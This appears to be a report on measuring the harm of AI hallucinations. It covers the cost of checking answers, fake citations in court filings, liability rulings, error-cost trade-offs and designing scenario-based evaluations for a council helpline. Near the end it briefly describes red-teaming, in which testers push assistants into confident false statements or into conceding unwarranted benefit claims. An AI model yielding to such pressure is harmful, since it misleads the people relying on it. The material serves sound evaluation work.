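The human check of HalluHard's judge gives a rough measure of the effort a high s requires. The two postgraduates took ten hours to check ten answers containing about 120 claims. Fan and colleagues explain that the students had to understand the cited papers first. If each student worked for ten hours, that is about five minutes per claim and an hour per answer. If ten hours was their combined time, it is half that.

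Either way, someone who used the assistant to save an hour's reading would lose much or all of the saving.

Simpler errors take much less work to catch. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what catches each kind of legal mistake. A free lookup tool catches citations to cases that don't exist. A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision, catches citations to overturned cases. Only a careful read catches a real case that doesn't support the point, and noticing a needless concession in an argument takes a lawyer who knows the client.

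A person who finds an error may still correct only the easy part. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but did not correct the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, added older models' incorrect summaries of rulings, and gave AI agents search tools to find the errors. An agent built on GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed rulings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

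Only 41% of the passages the agent flagged contained a planted error, so the 83% is less impressive than it looks. Of the 300 summaries from older models, only 42 were sound, so a checker that flagged almost everything would have done well on them. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Opus 4.8, 76% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 63% of the errors.

Even a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented, though it is a good reason to look elsewhere. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener, the free database behind Hicks's lookup tool, did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

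### Who found the false citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. In most of these cases, the person who filed the document missed the error and someone else found it.

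Opposing lawyers often notice AI errors in court filings, and sometimes the judge does, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified errors in a lawyer's filing, but her figures don't show how often each did.

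Some opposing lawyers catch the errors early. In *Mata v. Avianca*, opposing counsel and the judge challenged a brief that cited at least six invented decisions. The lawyers who had filed it then produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Checking a citation by asking the same chatbot for the full text has an s close to zero. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six invented cases in the opening brief. The defendant's lawyer then cited more, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations.

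Other opposing lawyers miss fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court found some that the other side apparently learned of only from the court's order. The court fined the lawyer responsible $10,000 and refused to award the other side its legal fees. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, opposing counsel had not spotted the nonexistent cases before a hearing, and the Minnesota judge objected to being left as "the last line of defense" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

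ABA Journal describes a dispute over a pet dog in which Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter refusing shared custody. The lawyer for her former partner, Torres Campos, replied without pointing out that the cases were invented, then cited them in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. The false citations became an issue only on appeal.

Two lawyers and a judge each had the chance to look up the cases. If each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the errors, the citations would have got past all three only one time in eight. But such chances are rarely independent, because a lawyer may assume that the opponent has checked, and a judge may assume that a case cited by both sides is real.

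### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on at least three unknowns:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing a false citation × share of those that someone notices and a court writes about.

The database can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many errors escape notice. A thousand recorded cases could come from 100,000 filings if 2% contained a false citation and courts recorded half of those, or from a million filings if 10% contained one and courts recorded 1% of those. The database also leaves out errors that lawyers fixed before filing, since no court ruled on them.

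*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American cases from the database with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives a rate of one in about 41,000. This rate underestimates how often AI-assisted filings contain a false citation, because the denominator includes every case in which nobody used AI and the numerator leaves out every error that nobody caught.

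The record doesn't show how groups of users compare either. In Vaquill AI's (2026) count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 of 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, but warns that such figures don't establish how the groups' error rates compare. People without lawyers may use AI more, or courts may check their filings more closely.

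Trends are hard to read for the same reason. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. He may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be older decisions that were added late.

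A real fall in the count could also mean that errors have become harder to spot, with misgrounded citations replacing invented cases. Stricter checking could raise the count even as errors become rarer.

Checking everything, instead of relying on complaints, avoids part of this problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. This audit can give a rate per published reference but not per AI-written reference, and it counts only references to works that don't exist. It also provides some evidence about d, because moderators of preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of these references, even though a search can expose each one.

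### Answers that change from day to day

Someone without access to an expert or a database might check an answer by asking again. Full Fact's first report, based on ten weeks of the charity's daily tests, gives some evidence of how well that would work. Staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But in a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one stopped answering coherently. Someone who asks only once can't tell that the answer would have been different the day before.

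Asking a chatbot the same question twice exposes only errors that vary. If the chatbot is wrong on three days in ten, at random, someone who gets a wrong answer has a 70% chance of getting a different one on another day. If it gives the same wrong answer every day, asking again will only reassure them. The safeguard Kalai and colleagues tested has the same weakness, because the model answers twice and abstains only if its answers disagree.

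Full Fact's report, which has the words "confidence problem" in its title, found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Nothing in such an answer prompts the reader to check it, and a chatbot that learned the old rule may well repeat it the next day.

### Whether rarer errors get less checking

A more accurate system could lower discoverability in two ways. Its users may stop checking, which lowers k. Its remaining errors may also be subtler, which lowers s even if people check as often as before.

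The law firm's lookups illustrate the second effect. Suppose the firm's old model produced eight invented cases and two misgrounded citations per hundred citations, and a new model produces one invented case and two misgrounded citations. Lookups catch about 40% of the old model's errors but only 18% of the new one's. Even so, the number of errors that get through falls from 6.0 to 2.5 per hundred citations, because the new model makes far fewer errors overall.

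This holds more generally. If e₁ and d₁ describe the old system and e₂ and d₂ the new one, the new system lets through more errors only if

e₂ × (1 − d₂) > e₁ × (1 − d₁).

Uncaught errors can't increase if e₂ is below e₁ × (1 − d₁), because 1 − d₂ can't exceed 1. For example, if people caught 60% of the old system's errors and the new system makes less than 40% as many, no more errors can get through than before, even if everyone stops checking. The danger is greatest where people used to check well and the new system is only somewhat better. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% but the share of errors people catch falls from 80% to 30%, the share of answers with an uncaught error rises from 2.0% to 2.8%.

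Measured error rates for legal citations fall on both sides of this threshold. Liu and colleagues compared ChatGPT models and found that the share of citations with a nonexistent case or a mismatched name was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. A lawyer who caught 90% of GPT-3.5's false citations would let through about 2.5 per hundred citations. A lawyer who checked nothing would let through 1.2 per hundred with GPT-4o and 6.6 with GPT-5.1.

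Newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. A lawyer with one hour to check a document would therefore verify a smaller share of its citations.

Rarer errors also make automated checkers less useful. Suppose a checker catches 84% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 10% of citations are false, about two thirds of its flags are right, but if 1% are false, only about one in seven flags is right. A lawyer who finds that six out of seven flags are false alarms may well start to ignore them.

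It is harder to establish from the court record whether people check trusted systems less. Some lawyers have relied on reputable tools without checking. Demir mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. But lawyers also fail to check ChatGPT, which Vaquill AI found in about 57 of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool. These cases can't show whether people check less when a tool makes fewer errors.

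There is also evidence that checking can increase for reasons unrelated to a tool's error rate. Courts now tell lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own, and some have refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who didn't. A hospital or insurer could require staff to check a fixed share of answers however reliable the system seems. That would keep k from falling, though s could still fall as obvious errors disappear.

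A direct test would be to plant the same errors in two sets of answers, one with many other mistakes and one with few, and compare how many of the planted errors reviewers catch. If they catch fewer in the cleaner set, d depends on the error rate, and a deployer can't reuse a value of d measured on an older, less accurate system.

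## How the cost of an error changes which system is safer

Counting only wrong answers would favour a system that never answers. To compare a system that answers more often with one that answers less often, a buyer also needs to know how bad a wrong answer is relative to how good a correct one is. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. A buyer can't use that ranking alone to choose between two systems when one gives both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

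### Two systems and 1,000 questions

System A below has the results of Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis publishes these results as rounded percentages, which are scaled here to 1,000 questions. The 90 questions counted as abstentions include some that it answered partly correctly. System B is invented.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
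| System A | 790 | 120 | 90 |
| System B (invented) | 500 | 20 | 480 |

If each error subtracts L points, A scores 790 − 120L and B scores 500 − 20L. The scores are equal when 290 = 100L, so B scores higher when L is greater than 2.9.

| Error penalty (L) | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 790 | 500 | A |
| 1 | 670 | 480 | A |
| 5 | 190 | 400 | B |
| 10 | −410 | 300 | B |

A gives 290 more correct answers than B and 100 more wrong ones. In a quiz game, the extra correct answers are probably worth the extra errors. In a tool that gives drug doses, a wrong answer surely does more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good, so B is the better choice.

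The ranking of real models can change in the same way. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on accuracy but trailed it by 2 points when L was 1. The 2-point gap could be chance, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare models, but GPT-5 no longer had its 12-point lead.

The penalty matters less if users catch errors. If they catch 80% of each system's wrong answers in time, and caught errors carry no penalty, A has 24 harmful errors and B has 4, so the crossover rises to 290 / 20, or 14.5. If a caught error carries a tenth of the penalty of a missed one, the crossover is about 10.4. If users trust B so much that they catch none of its errors, but still catch 80% of A's with no penalty, B has 20 harmful errors to A's 24 and is better only when L exceeds 72.5.

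Abstentions can also cause harm. Someone who asks an assistant whether chest pain needs an ambulance and gets no answer may wait at home. If each abstention loses K points, the crossover value of L becomes 2.9 + 3.9K, because B abstains on 390 more questions than A. With K at 1, B is better only when L exceeds 6.8. K can be close to zero if the assistant passes the question straight to a nurse.

A single L also weights all errors equally. Suppose that 118 of A's errors are trivial and do 1 point of harm each, while 2 are grave and do 100 points each. B makes 10 errors of each kind. A's errors then do 318 points of harm and B's do 1,010, so B does about three times the harm with a sixth of the errors. To find out whether a real system's errors vary this much in harm, someone has to grade them one by one.

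### Grading errors in clinical notes

Few studies do this grading, even in medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of AI-written medical summaries in which only one of the 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock GP consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts and ways of producing the notes. For each note, two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also marked as an omission any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician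 settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999, in notes | 49,590, in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row is calculated from the 450 notes. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A test that counted only false statements would have missed all 286 major omissions.

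The choice between two of the better prompts depended on how much harm each kind of error does. Over 25 notes, one prompt produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first is better if only hallucinations count. If all major errors count, the second is better as long as a major omission does more than a tenth as much harm as a major hallucination. With so few errors, chance could easily explain the difference in hallucinations, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference in omissions.

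"Major" still covers a wide range, from an unnecessary blood test to a fatal overdose, so the researchers also rated possible harm on a five-level scale based on how badly an error could hurt people and how many. One death is the second-highest level and several deaths are the highest. A grid combines the level of harm with the likelihood of the error.

The likelihood bands are coarse. Anything that happens less than 1% of the time counts as "very low", but an error in 0.5% of notes would affect 5,000 patients in a health service that writes a million notes. The "medium" band runs from 10% to 60%, so a new prompt could make an error five times as common without changing its band.

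GPT-4 is an old model, so the study's error rates are weak evidence about current products, and its method is more useful. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which used the study to improve its own note-writing product, and two of them scored the errors' effect on patient safety. An outside panel might have rated the errors as more serious.

### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

Engineers have a similar method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military introduced in the 1940s. A team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the result would be), occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how likely it is to slip past the existing checks). A 10 for detection means that almost nobody would notice the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number"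 and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

FMEA considers the same factors as the formula for expected harm, including the chance that someone catches the error, which the grid for clinical notes leaves out. But its ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without showing how much worse one is than another. A failure with a severity of 8 may be a thousand times worse than one with a severity of 4, but multiplying the ratings treats it as twice as bad.

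The example below, for a pharmacy's assistant, uses invented figures.

| | Tenfold error in a dose | Wrong opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | 9 | 2 |
| Occurrence rating | 2 | 7 |
| Detection rating | 4 | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 72 | 84 |
| How often it happens | 1 in 100,000 replies | 1 in 100 replies |
| Share that nobody catches | 30% | 50% |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $500,000 | $10 |
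| Expected cost per 1,000 replies | $1,500 | $50 |

A team that followed the risk priority numbers would fix the opening hours first, although the dose errors cost thirty times as much. In 2019, American and German car-industry bodies replaced the multiplication of ratings in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings and gives the most weight to severity.

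FMEA is still useful to a team with little data, because the team has to list what can go wrong and ask who would notice. The team can also use the ratings to focus on the most severe failures, however rare they seem. Problems arise when someone uses the product of the ratings as a measure of risk, or compares two systems by adding up their numbers.

A good average rating can also hide a few dangerous recommendations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a mean safety score of 4.01 for a system of several AI agents that recommends stroke treatment, and 3.70 for a single model. A hospital would still need to know how many recommendations were dangerous. The study charts harm separately, on a three-point scale.

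### One false statement and no credit

A scoring rule can fail a task for a single severe error, however good the rest of the work is. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built a benchmark of legal tasks with no partial credit. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task in which an AI agent reviews the contracts of a software company that another firm is buying for $458 million. The agent has to find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team and the board. It fails the task if the memo misses any of 57 criteria.

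Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. The current version adds a check for hallucinations, because Harvey had found that they strongly influence which documents lawyers prefer. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* defines a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A single material hallucination voids the credit for work that meets every criterion. A minor hallucination, which is a real error unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, does not change the score.

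Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria that each model meets, so the two ways of scoring can be compared.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

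Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranks first among the 15 leading entries by the average, but tenth by the official score. Its work contained more than one material hallucination per task, compared with about one every 33 tasks for OpenAI's Astra for Law. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience and is the source of the figures for System A, ranks thirteenth.

Most of the drop from over 90% to about 20% occurs because tasks receive no partial credit. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria on the first version, which had no hallucination check, but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. On the current version, hallucinations caused Astra for Law to fail at most about 3% of its tasks, but they may have greatly reduced Muse Spark's score.

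Averaging gives a minor error the same weight as a serious one. A memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria scores 98% whether it has a formatting fault or overlooks a clause that lets the company's biggest customer cancel its contract. The average also excludes hallucinations unless a criterion covers them. A veto suits a lawyer who would have to check the rest of a memo after finding one invented fact in it.

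However, the veto gives the same zero to a memo with one material hallucination, a memo with ten, and a blank page, although a misleading memo can do far more damage than a missing one. At the level of the whole task, the rule removes credit for good work but sets no penalty below zero, so a model that was going to miss a criterion anyway gets the same score if it also invents a fact.

A modest penalty would be enough to change the leader. If each material hallucination took points off the average share of criteria met, Astra for Law would overtake Muse Spark once the penalty reached about one percentage point. A single criterion in the sample task is worth more than that. So a buyer who finds the veto too harsh would still prefer Astra for Law, unless they thought that misleading a client mattered less than missing one criterion. (Small differences in the official score mean little with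 120 tasks. Astra for Law's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra amounts to seven of them.)

### What courts have charged for a false statement

Courts sometimes decide how much an error costs. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerns Jake Moffatt, who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

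Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt interest, fees and 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which was the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares.

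Two German courts ruled similarly in May 2026. In Hamm, a consumer association sued the operator of a cosmetic clinic's website. The site's chatbot had described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026) and ordered the company to stop making the claims. The court had allowed an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final in June.

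The other case, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. One summary wrongly associated a publishing house with subscription scams, though none of the linked pages did. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement and granted an interim injunction. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they had to check AI-generated text. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally remove liability for it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

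A Chinese court decided differently in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a campus of a real university, then promised the user 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim for damages, Sixth Tone reports, because users must prove both that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. A company could therefore owe damages in Vancouver for a false statement that would not make it liable in Hangzhou.

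These rulings make it harder for a deployer in Canada or Germany to justify choosing a less accurate system on the grounds that users will check its answers. Fewer people are harmed when users check, but the deployer can't count on a court to blame those who didn't.

### Who decides what an error costs

The company that chooses a system often pays only a small part of what the system's errors cost. Suppose that a correct answer from an airline's chatbot saves the airline $5 in staff time and saves the customer $5 worth of trouble. A wrong answer costs the customer $650, and one misled customer in a hundred gets the money back from the airline. An error therefore costs the airline $6.50 on average, so the airline's L is 6.50 / 5, or 1.3. The customers' L is close to 130. The airline would choose System A, and its customers would choose System B even if they caught 80% of the errors.

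Lost goodwill and legal fees would raise the airline's figure, which would only need to exceed 2.9 to change the choice. Liability would also raise it, but only slightly when losses are small. Moffatt spent months writing to Air Canada and waited until February 2024 for a decision, and most people would give up over a few hundred dollars. The case in Hamm suggests a partial remedy, because a consumer association can sue over a false statement that no single customer would take to court.

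Some of the people harmed by errors are not users. The Munich publisher had not asked Google anything, so it could not choose a more cautious system or check the answers before others read them. A survey of Google's users would have missed its losses.

No one is ideally placed to put a value on the harm from each kind of error. The deployer knows how people use the system but benefits from a low value. Users know how an error would affect them, but they may underrate rare disasters, and a student and a patient will give very different answers. Doctors can judge whether a mistake in a note would change a treatment, but they have less idea how much a week of needless worry matters to the patient. Regulators could set minimum values for deaths and serious injuries, but could hardly do so for every misstated refund rule.

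A deployer often doesn't need an exact value for L. It can calculate the crossover for its shortlisted systems, then ask the people who would bear the harm, or someone who represents them, whether an error is worse than that. If nurses put L at 10 and patients put it at 50, both groups should prefer System B when nobody catches the errors. If users catch 80% of the errors, the crossover is 14.5, which is between the two values. The choice then depends on whose losses count for more, which a more precise error rate would not settle.

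## How to build a scenario-based evaluation

A scenario-based evaluation tests a whole system on cases that represent one specified use. Suppose a council wants an AI assistant for its benefits helpline, which gets 10,000 enquiries a month. Residents will type questions into a chat window, and the assistant will answer from 300 council documents, including scheme rules, rate tables and staff guidance. It should pass any question it can't answer to a human adviser. The council, its rules and its results are invented.

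### Users, questions and harms

If the assistant gives the wrong closing time, a resident wastes a bus fare. If it wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for help, she may never apply, and nobody will find out. If it tells a tenant that he has three months to appeal when he has one, he could lose his home.

The council's benefits officers therefore start by listing who uses the helpline, what they ask and how a wrong answer could harm them. Before anyone has seen the assistant's answers, the officers define a serious error as one that could cause a resident to lose a benefit, a legal right or a home.

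*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), begins the same way. Developers list the common uses of their application, ask which risks apply to each and test the ones that matter most. The guide draws on a 2025 pilot described in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). In the pilot, 17 organisations with AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it, and no organisation could test its own product.

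Each organisation chose which risks to test for. The maker of a tool for screening job candidates measured bias by sex and race. Changi Airport measured how often its virtual assistant refused requests that it should have handled. Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for general problems such as toxic content.

The pilot is good evidence of how practitioners design tests, but not of how well the applications performed, because neither IMDA nor the foundation asked to see the results. Singapore turned the pilot into an ongoing programme in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

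The council borrows the airport's measure, because an assistant that passed every resident to an adviser would save no work.

### Sampling real questions by type

The officers collect a full year of phone notes, emails and website searches, because questions about new rates bunch in April. They sort the enquiries by type and draw 400 at random, keeping each type's share the same as in the full year.

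| Type of enquiry | Share of traffic | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, contacts and forms | 40% | 160 |
| Who qualifies, and for how much | 35% | 140 |
| Changes, such as a new job or a lodger | 20% | 80 |
| Appeals and threatened eviction | 5% | 20 |

Phone notes are an adviser's tidy summary of what someone asked. In a chat window, the same resident might write "got a letter saying i owe 340 but i rang in march" and not mention which benefit it concerns. To collect realistic wording, the council could have its advisers answer the chat window themselves for a month. It should replace names and addresses in these messages with invented ones instead of deleting them. (OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had caused false alarms in its check of GPT-5.5.)

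A quicker method is to have a language model write questions from the documents, as one firm in the Singapore pilot did for a road-safety chatbot. But questions written from a document can nearly always be answered from it, and they tend to use its vocabulary. Residents often use the wrong terms and ask questions the documents don't cover.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. These are enough to cover the main situations but too few to show that errors are rare. A system that makes no errors on 50 prompts could still get nearly 6% of such prompts wrong.

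### Questions the assistant should not simply answer

A random sample may contain only a few of the questions most likely to cause hallucinations. The officers therefore write 50 more cases of each of these kinds:

| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in the documents | Will the savings limit change next year? | Admit that it doesn't know and offer an adviser |
| Outdated document | How much can I have in savings? (Last year's limit is still in the collection.) | Give this year's limit |
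| False premise | How do I claim the free broadband grant? (The council has no such grant.) | Explain that the grant doesn't exist |
| Obscure but answerable | Does my fostering allowance count as income? | Give the rule, which is in a footnote |

Without the obscure questions, an assistant could do well by refusing to answer anything unusual. The obscure questions may also cause more hallucinations than the false premises do, as obscure items did in Fan and colleagues' short-question test.

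Marking these cases requires judging both whether the system answered and whether it should have, because declining to answer is correct only when the documents lack the answer. In *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that answers questions about climate laws and policies. They checked whether its answers matched the sources, whether it had answered at all, and whether it should have, given what the sources contained.

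The council reports these 200 cases separately. Trick questions are far more common in this set than in real traffic, so adding these cases to the 400 would make the assistant look worse than it would be for residents.

### Invented documents with known answers

To be sure that a question has no answer in 300 documents, someone has to read all of them. Starting with the facts and writing the documents afterwards avoids this problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes one such method, called RIKER.

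In RIKER, a program fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and sums of money. It then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across all three, so a question such as how many leases one landlord has can require several documents. The program takes the right answers from the database. Some questions have no answer because they are about people whose names the program never used, or about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause, so any specific answer to them must be a fabrication.

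Software can mark the replies against the database without a human or a second model. The program can also generate new documents whenever developers might have trained on the old ones. Roig generated four sets from the same settings and found that the best models' accuracy varied by less than 2% between sets.

Unanswerable questions are worth including because they can reveal differences between models that do about equally well on answerable ones. In the results for the smallest set of documents, the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 93.6% and 91.4% of questions about single documents correctly. But GLM-4.5 never invented an answer to an unanswerable question, while Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to 40.9% of them.

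The council could generate an imaginary borough's benefit rules in the same way, with an outdated rate table for each current one. But documents generated from templates are cleaner than a council's real files, which may include scanned letters and guidance that contradicts itself. Roig therefore treats a good result as necessary but not sufficient. An assistant that can't find the savings limit in the invented documents will presumably fail on the real ones too.

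### Writing the answer key, and finding its mistakes

For the real documents, two council officers who know the rules each write an answer to every question without seeing the assistant's reply. They note which facts a good reply must contain, which document supports them and when the answer will expire. At ten minutes a question, the 400 sampled questions take each officer about 67 hours. If the officers disagree, a senior officer decides, or accepts both answers if the rule is unclear.

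The answer key will still contain mistakes, and these matter more as systems improve. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong, and the assistant gets 3% of questions wrong. On nearly all the questions with a faulty reference answer, the assistant is right but is marked wrong, so the measured error rate is about 4.9%. If a better assistant gets only 1% wrong, the measured rate will be about 3.0%, so a two-thirds reduction in errors will appear as a reduction of about two fifths.

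Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for such mistakes in two older collections of news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their articles. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same summaries. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the label did not all agree, 41 in the first collection and 100 in the second. Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in the first collection and 87% in the second. With the corrected labels, the models' measured accuracy rose by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points.

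These gains are probably overstated. The reviewers were two of the researchers, and they saw each model's reasons before deciding. If they could not agree, a vote among five labels settled the case, and two of those labels came from the models under test. In the second collection, they reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed labels and assumed that the other 142 would follow the same pattern. Because they reviewed only disputed cases, they would have missed any summary for which the original label and the models' labels were all wrong.

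The council can avoid most of these problems by having an officer compare the assistant's reply and the key with the rules whenever the two differ, without knowing which is which. The officer also checks a random 50 of the replies that match the key. Without this second check, officers would find the mistakes in the key that lowered the assistant's score but miss those that raised it.

### Testing with scripts, attackers and ordinary users

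The officers test the exact version they plan to release, with its instructions, documents, search tool and link to the advisers. Each case is a conversation of up to four turns, because residents often leave out the important fact at first. In one case, a woman asks whether she can get help with her council tax, gets a correct answer, and then mentions that her partner is moving in next week. A case counts as an error if any reply contains a false or unsupported statement.

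NIST's pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) shows how much the choice of tester can matter. Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), each application went through three levels of testing, which the pilot report illustrates with prompts and instructions:

- In model testing, the application receives a fixed script. The script for a meal planner asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then asked for versions that were vegetarian, cost less than $50, served eight and suited someone with coeliac disease.
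- In red teaming, people try to make the application fail. Testers of a travel planner tried to make it state false information confidently, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.
- In field testing, people use the application for something they might really want, such as planning a trip of their own, and then fill in a questionnaire.

Assessors annotated 508 of the resulting dialogues. NIST combined their annotations with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

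| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Guide to TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Of its three scores, the travel planner got its best on the scripted test, while the meal planner got its worst there. The meal planner's script may have been harder than what people ask for when they plan their own meals. Each application's overall score is the worst of its three, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another. The scores don't show which application is best. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, uses three different models on three different tasks to prevent people from ranking them, because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

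For the helpline, the 400 sampled cases serve as the script. For red teaming, officers play residents who keep insisting that they must be entitled to a year's backdated payments because a neighbour got them. If the assistant eventually agrees, the council has found a fault to fix, but the test doesn't show how often residents will trigger it.

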